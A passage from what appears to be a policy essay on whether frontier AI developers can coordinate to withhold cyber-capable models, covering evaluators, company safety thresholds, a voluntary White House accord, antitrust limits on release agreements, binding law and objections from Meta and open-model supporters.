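Evaluators could help in both of the examples above. In the game, each company needs to believe its rival is likely enough to hold back, and an evaluator could confirm that the rival is holding back without revealing how the rival's model works. In the timing example, evaluators could tell a developer whether substitutes exist, and a developer that knows this waits longer and gains more from waiting. But evaluators can report only on companies that give them access, and attackers may get a substitute from another source.

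Slower development would also give each restriction more time to work. If coordinated checkpoints raised the average wait for a substitute from four months to eight, the developer in the example would withhold its model for 5.5 months instead of 2.8.

Shared thresholds would be harder to arrange. OpenAI's framework sets High and Critical levels for cybersecurity, but neither level bars a release if the company judges its safeguards sufficient. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol with a High rating and GPT-6 Astra with a Critical one. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold at all, and GovAI notes that version 3.0 dropped even the references to cyber operations that earlier versions contained. The two companies therefore restricted models over the same danger without sharing a definition of when a model is too dangerous to sell. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that developers may disagree about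 what makes a good risk assessment, and recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is adequate.

The July and September proposals also concern the development of new models more than access to finished ones. Perez makes the related point that they leave open who may stop a system already in operation. Two companies could agree to train models more slowly and still disagree about whether hospitals, independent researchers or the public should have access to the latest model.

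The White House accord of 29 September has a wider membership, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. NDTV Profit reports that President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and that it covers internal controls and outside auditors. Auditors could make a company's claims about its controls more credible, which would help rivals trust each other, but a company could pass an audit of its controls and still release a dangerous model.

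The leading companies continued to launch models rapidly after these announcements. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 four days later. Both companies kept their permissive versions restricted, so the launches support the claim that gated access can survive competition more than the claim that developers have slowed down.

### Antitrust and binding law

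The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade, which limits how far rival developers can restrain each other. A developer may decide on its own to withhold a model, and may consider its rivals' public actions. Agreeing with rivals to keep a product off the market, or not to launch it before a certain date, is legally much riskier.

A concern for safety may not be enough to justify an agreement between developers to limit releases. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a professional society's rule against engineers competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to poor work and endanger the public. The court rejected this defence because the law does not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful. AI developers could argue that shared testing standards are different from a ban on price competition,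 but coordinated limits on releases would invite the comparison.

Companies can cooperate more safely by lobbying together for legislation, which antitrust law generally allows. They can also ask the Justice Department how it views a planned arrangement before they begin, though its answer doesn't bind the courts. Congress could exempt specified safety agreements, but it would have to draw the exemption narrowly, or companies could use it to delay cheaper models as well as dangerous ones.

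Binding law would avoid much of this difficulty, because the government rather than a group of competitors would set the rule. The law could also penalize every developer that releases a model without adequate safeguards. In the game, this kind of penalty makes withholding the better choice whatever the rival does.

Few laws set binding requirements for stopping an AI system. Perez surveyed forty instruments for governing AI in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found such requirements in only seven. Congress had created no federal power to stop a system when he published the survey on 4 October.

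A law can also weaken restraint if officials apply it badly. In June the Commerce Department's order applied equally to Mythos 5, which Anthropic had limited to approved partners, and Fable 5, which anyone could buy. If careful companies expect the same treatment as careless ones, they gain less from being careful. A useful law would need published criteria and would need to preserve vetted defenders' access where possible. It would also apply only in the United States unless other countries adopted similar rules. For this reason, Anthropic recommends in its policy that governments harmonise their standards.

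### The objections of Meta and supporters of open models

Perez's list of company leaders who endorsed Amodei's essay includes no one from Meta. ETV Bharat reports that three days after the essay appeared, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. This view leaves each company to judge its own models, which works if every company judges well. Coordination is meant for cases in which a company judges badly.

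Supporters of open models object that restraint by a few companies keeps useful technology from everyone else. Commey lists privacy, outside scrutiny, competition and local control among the possible benefits of open weights. He also cites an argument by Kapoor and colleagues that the risk of an open model should be measured against the alternatives attackers already have. If a criminal can do the same damage with an existing tool, withholding the new model mainly hurts honest users. An agreement among the leading companies could also protect them from cheaper rivals, whether or not they intended it.

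The argument about alternatives is sound, but its conclusion depends on timing. When Mythos Preview appeared, the public models in the ExploitBench comparison were well behind it, and the open one was even further behind. An early open release would have given attackers a capability they lacked, and no one could have taken it back. The case for keeping the same model closed weakens as comparable open models appear.

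Developers of open models can therefore limit how long an agreement among closed developers remains useful. They may profit from wide use of their models even without charging for access, and so have less to gain from joining. If open models continue to lag behind closed ones by four to seven months, withholding a typical new model would protect defenders for no longer than that, even if Anthropic and OpenAI trusted each other completely. To protect defenders for longer, the two companies would have to bring open-weight developers, including those in China, into the agreement or help defenders finish their repairs in time.
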